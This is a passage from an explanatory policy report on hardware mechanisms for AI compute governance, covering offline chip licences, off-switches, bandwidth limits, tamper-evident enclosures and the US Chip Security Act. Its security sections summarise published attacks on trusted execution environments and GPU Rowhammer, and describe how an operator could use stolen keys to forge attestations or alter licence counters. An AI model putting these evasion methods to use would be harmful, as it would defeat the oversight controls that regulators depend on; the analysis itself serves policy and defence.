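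A higher threshold leaves much more room for error. At the same speed, the hidden 1 percent would need more than 30 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. To reach it within a year, the operator would have to hide almost a third of the data centre, and the power use or missing output would probably reveal this. A treaty with a low limit therefore needs far more complete, and probably more intrusive, verification than a rule about the largest runs.

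A verifier could look for hidden work on declared chips in several ways. It could require every chip to attest at all times that it is running approved software. It could also send surprise challenges that a chip can answer quickly only if it has the declared model in its memory, because a chip running another model would need time to load the right one. An operator hiding other work may also exaggerate how much computing power its permitted work takes, which the verifier could detect by repeating a sample of that work.

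These methods cannot detect chips in an undeclared building. If a developer trained a model there and then declared it, the verifier could notice that no attested runs traced the model back to its random initial weights. If the developer kept the model secret, the verifier would have nothing to check. A verifier can therefore use these methods to prove that a particular model took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, but not that its developer has trained nothing larger. To prove that, the verifier also needs a reliable register of chips and a way to find chips missing from it.

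### Who chooses the questions?

Attestation shows which program ran, but not whether that program reveals more than it should. A measuring program that copied part of the training data into its answer would have just as valid an attestation as one that answered only "yes" or "no". Someone therefore has to read the measuring program's code and decide what it may release.

Enough yes-or-no answers can reveal a secret. A verifier that could ask about any threshold could start with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and halve the remaining range with each answer. After ten questions, it would know the size of the run to within about 10²³ FLOP, which is nearly as good as seeing the exact figure. The parties therefore need to agree on how many questions the verifier can ask, as well as their content.

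Reviewing the code is also hard. The fingerprint is of the finished program, so reviewers must be able to rebuild exactly that program from the source code they have read. The fingerprint must also cover every setting that affects what the program does. Otherwise, an operator can change the program's behaviour through an omitted setting and still produce a valid attestation. Gloria Z reports that when the security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's system, it stressed that incomplete fingerprints are a source of vulnerabilities. The training software also needs some review because it could feed the measuring program false numbers, but developers may be reluctant to show it to anyone.

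In OpenMined's pilot, either organisation could refuse to sign the test program. A company legally required to run a regulator's program would not have that choice. If the regulator could also change the program without anyone else's approval, it could turn a check on the size of a training run into a search of the data.

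## Can a chip enforce a limit without reporting on its user?

In some proposals, the chip enforces a limit itself, so the regulator doesn't need to ask questions. The main one is the offline licence. Others restrict how fast chips can exchange data, or switch a chip off when it leaves a permitted area.

### How does an offline licence work?

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, described a version that a chipmaker could deliver as a firmware update. Each licence is a small file that names one chip and gives it an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. The example in the paper allows 10¹⁵ cycles. An H100 runs at roughly 1.7 billion cycles a second, so the licence would last it almost a week:

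10¹⁵ ÷ (1.7 × 10⁹) ≈ 588,000 seconds ≈ 6.8 days

The process has five steps:

1. The owner sends the chip's identification number to the issuer, which might be a national regulator or a treaty body.
2. If the issuer approves, it writes a licence for that chip, with a serial number and an allowance, and signs it with a secret key.
3. The owner loads the licence onto the chip, which checks the signature and the identification number. The chip also checks that the serial number is higher than any it has accepted before, so that nobody can use a licence twice.
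4. The chip permanently records the serial number and adds the allowance to a counter.
5. The chip works normally while the counter runs down. At zero it stops until the owner loads another licence.

None of this requires the chips to be connected to the internet. An owner could email the issuer a list of chips and carry the licences into the data centre on a memory stick.

Chipmakers already sell products with similar controls. Intel On Demand lets customers activate extra features on some processors after buying them, and Nvidia restricted cryptocurrency mining on some of its chips in 2021. Petrie thinks a licence would probably be simpler to build than the mining restriction, because the chip would not have to detect what kind of task it was running.

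The issuer learns when someone requested a licence for a particular chip. Repeated requests also show roughly how long the chip has been running. They do not show whether it was training a model or answering prompts, and they contain nothing about cloud customers or end users.

Petrie notes that an issuer might also require an application to give the owner's identity, the chip's location and the purpose of the work. Owners might save up licences so that they could keep running their chips after the issuer stopped approving new ones. To prevent this, the issuer could refuse to grant more licences until the chip attested that it had used its old ones, which would require the chip to report on its licences but nothing else.

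### Which rules could a licence enforce?

Licences suit export controls best. If inspectors found chips missing from a data centre in Malaysia, the issuer could stop renewing their licences, and the chips would stop working once their owner had used up any remaining licences.

However, a smuggler could keep applying in the name of a front company that claimed to have the chips, so the issuer needs other evidence of who has them. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) concludes that on-chip controls would need a system for tracking ownership and, where necessary, inspections to check for tampering.

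Training thresholds are harder to enforce this way. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a worldwide "pause button" for AI development, would give each chip a budget in FLOP instead of clock cycles. But a threshold applies to a whole training run, which uses many chips. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 H100s needs only 10²¹ FLOP from each, and an H100 at 40 percent of its peak speed performs that many in about 29 days on any workload. A budget small enough to block the run would therefore stop every busy chip about once a month, and the issuer would need to know what each chip had been doing to decide whether to renew its budget.

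A flexHEG guarantee processor could avoid this by blocking any step that would take a run's total over the limit.

### Firmware or thousands of small switches?

The firmware design relies on security features that the H100 already seems to have, according to Nvidia's public documentation. The chip must also record old licences in memory that can't be rewritten, and Petrie guesses that a chip might have only tens or hundreds of spare bits for this. If it had 100 and each licence used one, the licences would have to last about 18 days each to cover five years.

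A firmware check also happens in one place, so an attacker who bypasses it unlocks the whole chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading the check over thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block controls a minor but essential operation, such as adding numbers or routing data, and has its own usage allowance, which is zero when the chip starts. To get more, the block generates a random number, which the owner sends to the issuer. The issuer returns a signed reply that works only for that number. If a block runs out, it stops working and the chip's calculations go wrong.

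The blocks would take up little space. Petrie estimates that each needs at most 40,000 transistors, and an H100 has 80 billion:

10,000 blocks × 40,000 transistors = 400 million transistors

400 million ÷ 80 billion = 0.5 percent

This design sends slightly more information out of the chip. Petrie puts it at about 10 kilobytes per request, which is roughly right for 1,000 blocks that each have a 16-byte random number. With 10,000 blocks, it would be about 160 kilobytes. The random numbers don't describe the workload, but an operator that keeps its data centre off the internet would want proof that they are random and contain no hidden data.

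| | Firmware licence | Embedded off-switch |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that could have it | New chips and some already sold | New chips only |
| What the owner sends | The chip's identification number | A new random number from every block |
| Time to develop | 3 months for a first version, 6 for a sturdier one | Probably 2 to 4 years |
| Time to spread | About a year from the start of work | Several more years, as new chips replace old ones |
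| Stage reached | Published design | Published design |

The times for the firmware licence are Petrie's rough estimates from 2024. His estimate of two to four years is for hardware-based licensing in general, and CNAS similarly estimates 18 months to four years for securing the hardware. All these estimates assume that a leading chipmaker does the work, but Nvidia publicly opposes kill switches. In April 2026, Ansari still classed off-switches among the mechanisms without a working prototype.

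### Could slower links prevent large training runs?

Large training runs need thousands of chips that exchange data quickly, whereas a model can usually answer prompts on far fewer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a limit based on this difference. Chips would have fast links within a small group, called a pod, and slow links to everything outside it. The slow links are meant to make large training runs take about 100 times as long.

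Ansari cites a proposal for a limit of 1 gigabyte (GB) a second outside the pod, which originated in a US Commerce Department request for comment. A simplified example shows what it might do. Suppose that a developer trains a model with 500 billion weights on 100,000 H100s, using 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100,000 steps. At 40 percent of peak speed, each step takes about 15 seconds and the run takes 17.5 days. After every step, the pods have to combine their corrections to the weights. At two bytes per weight, that is 1,000 GB, which would take 1,000 seconds to send through a 1 GB per second link:

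(15 + 1,000) ÷ 15 ≈ 68 times as long

The run would take more than three years if each pod had only one such link. But if a pod had 100 chips, each with its own 1 GB per second link, the chips could split the data and send it in 10 seconds. The run would then take about a month, so the limit's effect depends heavily on how officials word it.

Newer training methods weaken it further. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* cites Google DeepMind research in which training used about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth and produced a comparable model. If the pods in the example combined their corrections once every 100 steps, the run would take about a month even with one link per pod. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

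The limit would also hinder legitimate work. Climate models and other large scientific simulations often need thousands of chips that exchange data constantly. A very small pod could not run a large model. The 500 billion weights in the example would fill the memory of at least 13 H100s, so a pod of eight would be too small. Ansari found no published analysis of what speed would stop the largest training runs without slowing other demanding work. A regulator could exempt scientific computing, but someone would have to check that the exempt chips were not training models.

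Data centres could impose such limits within a year by using slower cables or separating groups of chips, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. Inspectors or cameras would have to confirm that nobody had changed the wiring. Chips could instead encrypt their connections and exchange data only with approved partners. This would require less observation, but chipmakers would probably take years to develop it.

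### Could a chip apply the rules entirely by itself?

In the first version of flexHEG, David "davidad" Dalrymple imagined chips that would enforce an internationally agreed set of rules without sending anything to any authority. Governments would not need to know who owned a chip or where it was, and the rules would forbid any later update that made chips report on their owners.

Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, now consider this infeasible, at least for early versions. A chip cannot detect its user's intent. Nobody would have good reason to trust such hardware until it had been widely used, so inspectors would need to visit occasionally and would need a list of owners and locations. It is also very hard to define "reporting" precisely enough for a chip to reject every update that introduces it.

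A narrower rule about location might work with less information. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests that chips could switch themselves off or limit their functions in unauthorised places, as a supplement to export controls. Petrie and colleagues describe how a chip could do this without identifying itself. It would send an anonymous signal to a trusted landmark, time the reply, and restrict itself if it could not show that it was in a permitted area. The landmark's operator could not single out one owner's chips, but could refuse to answer anonymous signals, and chips would then have to identify themselves or stop working.

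### What power does the issuer gain?

A regulator that receives a damaging report still has to act on it, for example by imposing a fine that the company can challenge in court. A licence issuer can enforce a limit just by withholding the next licence. Petrie points out that an off-switch has to rely on withholding licences, because a chip's owner could block any stop signal.

The consequences can affect people who have broken no rule. Suppose a hospital rents AI chips from a cloud provider to analyse scans. The provider holds the licences, so a dispute between the provider and the issuer could stop the hospital's work, as could a network failure or a design flaw in the security blocks. If someone destroyed every copy of the issuer's keys, the chips would never work again.

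Governments have similar worries on a larger scale. A country that runs its public services on imported chips would depend on the issuer's goodwill, even if the issuer never refused a licence. Ansari considers this dependence a bigger obstacle to remote disablement than the engineering, and expects many states to find it unacceptable.

One remedy is to require several parties to sign each licence. Petrie suggests the threshold might be, for example, two-thirds of a group of approved regulators. With nine regulators, six would have to agree and any four could block a licence. Petrie and colleagues also consider requiring every government in a group to sign, or only one of them. If one signature were enough, no government could cut off a buyer alone, but a smuggler would need to deceive only the most careless issuer. If all had to sign, smuggling would be harder, but every government would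 have a veto over everyone's chips. Ansari rates a related idea, in which several parties must approve each large training run, as speculative. Nobody has built a prototype or settled who would choose the signatories or what would happen if one did not respond.

Longer licences would give an operator time to fix a fault or appeal against a refusal. Petrie suggests making them last for days, so that operators could restore a broken connection or send the data by satellite or courier. A three-month licence would be safer for the hospital, but 3,200 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP before it expired. Completing the same run within a one-week licence would take about 41,000 H100s.

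A long licence also does not help after a power cut, because both designs lose any unused allowance when the chip switches off. The operator could load a spare licence with the firmware design, but not with the main embedded design, because its blocks would generate new random numbers and need new signatures.

A third remedy is to slow unlicensed chips instead of stopping them. Ansari describes a proposal from the research organisation RAND in which a chip without a licence runs at 1 percent of its normal performance. A scan that normally takes one second to analyse would take 100 seconds, which a hospital might tolerate in an emergency, but a service with thousands of users would effectively shut down. Enforcement would be only slightly weaker, since 100,000 smuggled chips would do the work of 1,000.

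Petrie and colleagues also propose a "bill of rights" for chips, a set of uses that would still be permitted after an owner lost their licence. It could cover small clusters and particular programs that authorities had approved in advance, such as the hospital's scanning software. But nobody could reliably force owners to update these rules, so a loophole, or the approval of a model that later turned out to be dangerous, might be permanent.

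### Is this less intrusive than reporting?

A chip can enforce a limit without recording anyone's work, which leaves no record for a hacker to steal or a later government to search. Petrie and colleagues think that enforced rules could be more private and more secure than verification. Petrie also expects that licences could allow sales to customers whom export controls would otherwise exclude, which might leave those buyers freer than they are now. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* proposes licensing for less trusted buyers, or for a future in which the risks from AI justify it, rather than for everyone today.

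The opposite view is that being watched imposes less on owners than needing permission. An owner who has to report can still use the chip, and the government has to justify any punishment afterwards, whereas a licensing system makes owners satisfy the issuer first, even if nobody suspects them of anything. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that whoever sets the rules could "very cheaply exert great power" over how people use the chips, while hardware that only verified claims would give states no new means of coercion. They conclude that building chips that only verify, with no forced updates, is probably the best way to preserve the spirit of Dalrymple's idea. Owners might also choose to bind their own chips to a rule for a fixed period.

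The second view is more convincing for the designs that exist today, because an offline licence gives its issuer control over chips without much reducing what the issuer must observe. To enforce export controls, the issuer needs to know who has each chip and roughly where it is, the same information a location check would provide. To enforce a training threshold, it needs either reports on the work or a guarantee processor, which nobody has built.

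The licence adds a way to act against people whom courts cannot reach. This is a strong reason to use it for exports to places where smuggling is common, because a location check can show that a chip has disappeared but cannot stop it from working. The reason is much weaker for a domestic cloud provider, which a regulator can inspect, fine or take to court.

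## How secure is the hardware these measures rely on?

Intel, AMD and Nvidia built their trusted execution environments for customers who rent computers in someone else's data centre. A hospital that analyses scans on a rented server, for example, wants to hide them from the provider's administrators and from any hacker who takes over the provider's software. But the hospital still relies on the provider to stop anyone from opening the server and attaching equipment to it.

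A regulator can't rely on the operator to keep the hardware secure, because the operator might be the one cheating. A company that wants to hide a training run owns the building and employs the guards. It can take a server apart, study it for months and destroy a few others while practising an attack.

Chipmakers don't promise to stop an attacker who has physical access to the machine. According to Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, threat models for confidential computing, which set out the attacks its designers try to stop, have always excluded physical attacks. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objected that physical access is exactly the threat such hardware should protect against, though Intel had published these limits in 2021. Either way, a machine's owner has physical access to it, so a regulator who used a trusted execution environment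 (TEE) against the owner would be relying on a protection that its maker disclaims.

### How did researchers break Intel's and AMD's protections?

University researchers published three attacks on server processors within about a month in autumn 2025. All three require someone to open the server and connect a small device to its memory, which an operator can easily do.

Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University tested the WireTap attack on SGX, an early Intel trusted execution environment (TEE), in servers with DDR4 memory. They recovered secret keys by recording encrypted data as it passed between the processor and its memory (Underhill, 2025, *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness*). Keysight says the equipment for WireTap and a second attack, Battering RAM, costs between $50 and $1,000.

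Battering RAM, an attack developed at KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham, worked on both Intel and AMD servers with a device that cost less than 50 euros. It could alter protected memory as well as read it. According to KU Leuven, an attacker could do this without leaving a trace, for example by using a data centre's maintenance staff.

Intel said both attacks fell outside the protection it offered, and it did not plan to list them in the public catalogue of security flaws. It added that some newer processors have a stricter memory setting that gives extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. It advised anyone relying on a TEE to find out how well its owner protects it physically.

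The third attack, TEE.fail, worked on newer processors with DDR5 memory. Chuang, Seto and colleagues built the equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000, whereas earlier research had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000. An attacker also needs control of the server's operating system, which an operator already has.

These processors encrypt the same value in the same place in memory identically every time, so someone watching the encrypted traffic can recognise repeated values and work out secrets from them. Intel's earlier design for personal computers did not have this weakness, but it could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, and Intel gave up some security in the newer design to protect a terabyte.

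Chuang and colleagues took an attestation key from an Intel machine that had every security update. With that key they could sign an attestation for any software, whether or not it was running in a TEE. They also presented the attestation of an Nvidia GPU in another computer as their own, so their workloads passed Nvidia's checks while running without protection. They extracted signing keys from a program inside a TEE on AMD's newest server processors, despite a feature that hides encrypted data from the operator's software.

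Neither Intel nor AMD offered a fix. Intel repeats in *TEE.fail* (2025) that physical attacks are out of scope, and lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6 as affected. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that an update cannot change the memory encryption in existing processors. A fix would therefore require new processors.

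Some businesses already use TEEs the way a regulator would, as protection against the machine's owner. One is Secret, a blockchain network that runs private contracts on computers belonging to many people and had a market value of $57 million. All of its computers shared one master key, and Chuang and colleagues showed that they could obtain it by attacking a single computer, exposing the whole network's private data. A regulator who put the same secret in every chip would take the same risk.

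### How well does Nvidia protect its own chips?

TEE.fail bypassed Nvidia's checks by compromising the Intel processor beside the GPU. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) examined the GPU's own protections. They took the position of an operator who controls the host computer's software and can inspect the data travelling between the processor and an H100. They needed only a server with confidential computing turned on.

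The most important protections held. Commands to the GPU's management processor were encrypted in transit, and the host could no longer read most of the GPU's control settings. Only 1,042 of the about 4.2 million locations that the researchers probed returned a value. The researchers could not tell what those values meant, because Nvidia doesn't publish that information.

However, Nvidia left some of the information around the commands unencrypted. An attacker could see when the processor called on the GPU and might reorder, repeat or drop calls. Large data transfers also took longer than small ones, which could reveal something about a customer's activity. These flaws are much less serious than the theft of a key. Gu and colleagues reported them to Nvidia and recommended that it encrypt the remaining information.

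Researchers could not check how Nvidia protects the software that carries customers' data and programs to the GPU, because that software is closed. It was also unclear which of the GPU's security processors produces attestations, because an Nvidia talk and Nvidia's patents described this differently. A company renting a server may be content to trust Nvidia on these points, but a rival state that had to accept attestations under a treaty probably would not be.

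Gu and colleagues also left out attacks in which someone opens the chip's package to probe the circuits inside. They describe these as difficult and likely to destroy the chip. These obstacles would not deter a government with thousands of H100s, though they would deter a thief with only one.

### Can someone attack a GPU without touching it?

A different group of attacks, called Rowhammer, needs only permission to run programs on the GPU. An attacker who repeatedly reads some memory cells can disturb neighbouring cells until a stored 0 turns into a 1 or the reverse, which is called a bit flip. Enough well-placed bit flips let an ordinary user take over the machine.

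The table shows how quickly these attacks improved on one Nvidia workstation card, the RTX A6000. Error correction repairs single bit flips. The IOMMU limits which parts of the computer's memory a device can reach.

| Attack | Published | Bit flips per gigabyte | What the attacker could do | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | July 2025 | 16 | Make AI models less accurate | Error correction |
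| GeForge | April 2026 | 18 | Control the whole computer | Error correction or the IOMMU |
| GPUBreach | April 2026 | 45 | Control the whole computer | Error correction |
| GDDRHammer | April 2026 | 758 | Control the whole computer | Error correction or the IOMMU |
| GPUThor | September 2026 | 114,488 | Control the whole computer | Neither |

Nvidia urged customers to turn on error correction after GPUHammer, The Hacker News (2025) reported. Many customers leave it off because it can slow the card by up to 10 percent and uses about 6 percent of its memory. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) found two cloud providers that had error correction off by default. Their attack could read other users' encryption keys and language model weights. BleepingComputer's *New GPUBreach attack enables system takeover via GPU rowhammer* reported that Nvidia told the researchers it might update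 its security notice, and that Google paid them $600 for reporting the problem.

Error correction no longer fully protects GPUs against bit flips. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) produced groups of two or three bit flips that error correction could not repair, and used them to take over a machine with an Nvidia A6000 GPU. They needed four days to prepare the attack and less than two minutes to carry it out. Nvidia asked the team to keep the findings private until 25 August 2026, when it planned to issue a security notice.

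None of these attacks has yet worked on the chips that matter most for compute governance. GPUThor caused bit flips on four workstation cards from Nvidia's Ampere generation, the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. It caused none on the GPUs with high-bandwidth memory that the team tested. The H100 uses this kind of memory. *GPUHammer* (2025) says that the error correction built into it makes attacks harder "but not impossible". Nvidia's notice lists Hopper and Blackwell among the generations that Rowhammer may affect.

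When the operator is honest, the danger to cloud customers is another customer on the same GPU. Nvidia's confidential computing reduces this danger by giving each GPU to one customer at a time. A dishonest operator gains less from Rowhammer, because it already controls the computer. But if a chip kept its record of completed operations, or its remaining licence allowance, in ordinary GPU memory, the operator might be able to change the total by flipping the right bits. Designers can avoid this by keeping such records inside the processor.

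### Which measures do the attacks undermine?

The attested workload is the measure most exposed to TEE.fail. An operator with a stolen Intel key could skip the agreed program that counts the operations and sign any answer it liked.

Verifiers could limit the damage by registering each server's certificate. They would then notice if thousands of servers used the same stolen key, and the operator would have to steal a key from every server. That would be tedious but possible. About 38,000 H100s could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, and at eight to a server they would fill 4,750 servers. A report that Schneier quotes puts the attack at three minutes:

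4,750 × 3 minutes ≈ 238 hours ≈ 10 days

In practice the work would take longer, because someone would have to shut down, open and restart each server. But a company with several teams could probably finish within a few weeks.

Location checks are less vulnerable. In the design described earlier, the GPU signs the landmark's random number with its own key. According to Gu and colleagues, Nvidia gives each GPU a unique key when it makes the chip, and on the H100 only a small security processor can read it. Chuang and colleagues stole the processor vendors' keys, not the GPU's. They did borrow a genuine GPU's attestation from another computer, but that would not hide a smuggled chip. A reply from the smuggled chip in China would arrive too late, and a reply from another GPU in Malaysia would be signed with the wrong key.

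This argument depends on how the check works. If the software that answers the landmark used an attestation from the Intel or AMD processor instead of the GPU's signature, a decoy could use a stolen key to pose as the missing server. Outsiders who don't know Nvidia's method can't tell whether its tracking software has this weakness. Someone might also extract the GPU's key in a laboratory, though neither TEE.fail nor the study by Gu and colleagues did so.

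Chuang and colleagues report that, since TEE.fail, some businesses have begun to accept a TEE only if they can confirm that it is in a secure cloud data centre, where strangers can't attach equipment to it. Others are drawing up lists of individual processors they know are in safe places. Both steps help a customer who trusts the cloud provider, but not a regulator who suspects the provider, unless someone independent guards the building.

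Reading everything inside a chip would not let its owner write new offline licences, because the chip checks the issuer's signature but doesn't hold the secret key that produces it. The owner would instead have to make the chip skip the check or reset its counter, and none of these studies tried that.

Cloud invoices, zero-knowledge proofs and repeating parts of a run on a jointly guarded cluster would still be useful if every TEE were broken.

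Broken TEEs also threaten the privacy they were meant to provide. If a regulator sends secret test questions to a TEE in a developer's building, the developer could read them. If the developer sends its model to a TEE in the regulator's building, the regulator could copy the weights. OpenMined's pilot avoided both problems by using Microsoft's cloud, where neither side had access to the machine, but both then had to trust Microsoft.

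### Would a secure enclosure help?

An AI chip would need a physical barrier to resist tampering by an owner with tools. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes several for flexHEG, the design that puts a guarantee processor beside each AI chip. A tamper-evident enclosure shows an inspector that someone has opened it. A tamper-responsive one disables the chip when it detects an intrusion. A third design derives a secret key from tiny physical features of the enclosure. Cutting into the enclosure changes those features, so the chip can no longer reconstruct the key.

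Engineers have used secure enclosures for decades to protect small processors that store encryption keys. An AI chip is much harder to enclose. An H100 gives off up to 700 watts of heat and must exchange large amounts of data with neighbouring chips. Cooling and cables must pass through the enclosure, and each opening could let an attacker in. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed this as an unsolved problem, along with keeping such enclosures affordable.

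Reliability would also matter, because an enclosure that disabled a chip by mistake would destroy expensive equipment. If one in 1,000 enclosures did this each year, an operator with 100,000 chips would lose 100 of them, on top of about 450 that might fail anyway. Making the enclosures less sensitive would reduce accidental losses, but it would also make it easier for an attacker to tamper with a chip without triggering the enclosure.

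There seems to be no published independent test of an enclosure built for an AI chip, and there is not yet a working guarantee processor or embedded off-switch to test. But outsiders have attacked commercial TEEs for years and found many flaws that the makers missed. The first governance chips are unlikely to have fewer.

### Who would try to break it?

How secure the hardware has to be depends on who attacks it. A company, a smuggling ring and a state could all afford the equipment for the TEE.fail attack, but they differ in what else they can do and in what they have to lose.

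A large AI company has skilled engineers and complete access to its own servers. But tampering with thousands of them would involve many employees, any of whom might report it. Courts could also reach the company's offices, bank accounts and executives. If tampering were likely to be discovered and the penalties were severe, fairly weak hardware security might be enough.

Smugglers have less to fear from an inspection because they have usually sold the chips by the time it takes place, but they can't profit if unlocking a chip costs more than the markup. The prices in the Super Micro case work out at roughly $18,000 per H100-equivalent, and smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. That leaves about $9,000 to spend on unlocking each chip, and sometimes twice that. Needing a week of laboratory work per chip would probably ruin the business, but it would hardly be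 affected if one stolen key could unlock every chip.

A state can use methods that make no commercial sense. It could destroy 1,000 chips while learning how to open them, which would cost about $18 million at the same prices. Those chips would be less than 0.2 percent of the number that Epoch AI thinks smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. A state could also bribe or threaten a chipmaker's employees to get signing keys, which might be easier than attacking the chips. Honest operators are also at risk from states. KU Leuven names state surveillance as one way an attacker might reach a server.

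Most proposals for compute governance need hardware that can withstand at least one of these attackers with unsupervised physical access to the chip. Commercial trusted execution environments (TEEs) do not reliably withstand even the first of them.

### Is it enough to know that someone has tampered?

Tamper-evident hardware is easier to engineer than tamper-proof hardware because it doesn't have to defeat every method an attacker might try. It only has to ensure that an attempt leaves a mark the attacker can't hide and an inspector can find. It therefore makes sense to combine this simpler hardware with inspections.

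*Technical Options* suggests tamper-evident enclosures for situations where inspectors have access and misuse does not have to be stopped immediately. The enclosures would suit a rule about reporting large training runs, since regulators can fine a violator months later. But an operator could finish a dangerous training run before the next inspection, so they would not suit a treaty meant to prevent even one such run.

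Inspectors would not need to examine every chip. Suppose that an operator with 100,000 H100s tampered with 3,200 of them, enough to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in three months. If inspectors examined 100 chips at random, the chance that they would pick at least one of the altered chips is:

1 − (1 − 0.032)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.96

If inspectors recognised tampering only half the time, they would have to examine about 190 chips for a similar chance of catching it. The inspection could take place after the run had ended, because a broken seal stays broken. The operator might throw away the altered chips and say they had failed, but losing 3,200 in three months would look suspicious when about 110 is normal.

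Such an inspection is much less intrusive than reading prompts or code. It applies to the chip operator, and an inspector who checks a seal learns nothing about what the chip was computing. Inspectors would still see the inside of a data centre, including how many machines it had and how they were connected, which its owner might want to keep secret.

The servers in use today are not tamper-evident in this sense, since Battering RAM leaves no trace. Seals on the cases would help, but technicians have to open servers to replace faulty parts. Someone independent would have to watch each repair, or the operator would have to film it and have the server resealed. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* notes that many data centres already have video surveillance, which could supplement visits. It also says that there are limits to how thorough inspections can be,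 and that hardware that prevents tampering would be better.

For domestic rules, tamper-evident hardware with inspections still looks like a better choice than tamper-proof hardware. Regulators already have legal authority to enter a company's buildings, and the hardware only has to make cheating risky. Waiting for a tamper-proof AI chip would delay the rules for years, with no guarantee that anyone could make one.

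### What if a state refuses to let inspectors in?

The case for inspections is much weaker across borders. American officials can't inspect a data centre in China unless the Chinese government lets them, and a smuggler's customer there has no reason to care about a broken seal. Tamper-evident hardware therefore adds little to export controls once a chip has reached China. It is more useful in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, where the government may cooperate and inspectors who find a damaged enclosure could expose a smuggling ring before it moves the rest of its chips.

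A treaty could require its members to admit inspectors, but a member could still delay a visit, declare a building a military secret or leave the treaty. Refusing an inspection would warn the other side but would not stop the chips inside from working.

One response is for the licence issuer to renew a chip's offline licence only after inspectors have checked its seal. A state that shut inspectors out would then eventually lose the use of its chips. But this would give the issuer the power over foreign computing that makes licences hard for governments to accept. The hardware would also again have to resist a state, which could start trying to bypass the licences as soon as the inspectors left.

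Another option is to keep the chips where inspectors can visit them. A government that distrusted a buyer could refuse to export chips to it but let it rent them in a third country that admitted inspectors from both sides. The buyer would have to trust that nobody there was attacking the TEEs that protected its data. A state is unlikely to accept that for military work, but a company training a commercial model might.

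If neither arrangement is possible, the hardware has to resist tampering without outside help, though not necessarily forever. Today's chips might make up only 16 percent of the world's AI compute after two years, so an enclosure that took a state two years to defeat would protect them until they mattered much less. But nobody has measured how long an enclosure would last, and a method that took two years to discover might then open every other chip of the same design in a day.

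## What would current rules collect, and about whom?

The compute rules now in force in the United States, or close to it, rely mostly on registers, audits and questions about customers, and none needs a tamper-proof chip. The main measures are the Chip Security Act, which Congress may soon pass, Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, and a Commerce Department rule of November 2026 on renting chips abroad.

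### How did a tracking requirement become a choice of methods?

Representative Bill Huizenga's *Chip Security Act*, introduced in May 2025, would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to stop exports of any advanced AI chip that lacked a mechanism for verifying its location. The mechanism could be hardware, firmware, software or a physical safeguard, so even this version would not have required redesigned chips.

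A replacement text from that July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), extended the deadline to a year and listed ways to comply:

- regular audits or inventories at the site that the exporter had declared
- regular certificates from a company with its headquarters in the US, stating that it controls its chips and can account for all of them
- a signal-delay check through a trusted landmark
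- any other method that Commerce thinks can verify location with significant confidence.

An exporter could therefore comply by sending an auditor, without changing anything on the chip.

In June 2026 Huizenga offered a third version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), as an addition to the annual defence bill. It requires each exported chip to have a mechanism that allows "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a country of concern, such as China, but it no longer requires location verification as such. The list of methods is almost the same, although the amendment calls the companies' certificates "attestations", meaning statements by a company rather than messages signed by a chip.

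| | May 2025 bill | July 2025 draft | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What exporters must be able to verify | Location | Location | Whether a chip has been illegally diverted |
| Deadline for the requirement | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Methods named | None | Audits, company certificates, signal checks | Audits, company certificates, signal checks |
| Study of workload verification | Yes | Apparently deleted | Not mentioned |
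| Remote shutdown | Study of ways to alter illegally acquired chips | Not required, not forbidden | Not required, not forbidden |

Under the June text, Commerce could also set different requirements for different regions and companies. It might demand signal checks from a new cloud company in Malaysia but accept a certificate from an American company that runs its own data centre in Sweden.

### What would the Commerce Department learn?

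An auditor sees how many chips an operator has at a site. Commerce learns from a certificate only that a company can account for its chips. A signal check shows roughly where a particular chip is. The amendment describes the audits and certificates as "periodic" and leaves Commerce to decide how often they happen.

Most of this information might never reach the government. The amendment suggests a rule under which companies would have a reasonable time to check or repair a mechanism that failed to confirm a chip was where it should be, and would then report the failure to BIS, Commerce's export-control bureau. BIS would hear about missing chips and attempts at tampering, but not about every successful check.

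However, all three versions allow Commerce to keep a record of exported chips, with the location and "current end-user" of each one. In export law, an end-user is the company or person abroad that receives and uses the goods. For AI chips, this is normally the chip operator, not somebody typing prompts. The 2025 versions let Commerce demand the necessary information from companies with export licences. The 2026 amendment extends that power to cover anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or shipping the chips.

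The privacy protections are limited. The May 2025 bill requires Commerce to "prioritize confidentiality" when it introduces a second stage of mechanisms, and the later versions require it to prioritise reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks. The June amendment also requires Commerce to consult privacy experts, ask the public how companies should share information securely, and explain how the rules would work in countries with data privacy laws. It applies the confidentiality section of existing export law, which keeps much of what companies submit from the public but not from officials. No version limits how long Commerce may keep the record or forbids using it for other purposes.

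### Could the Act lead to checks on workloads?

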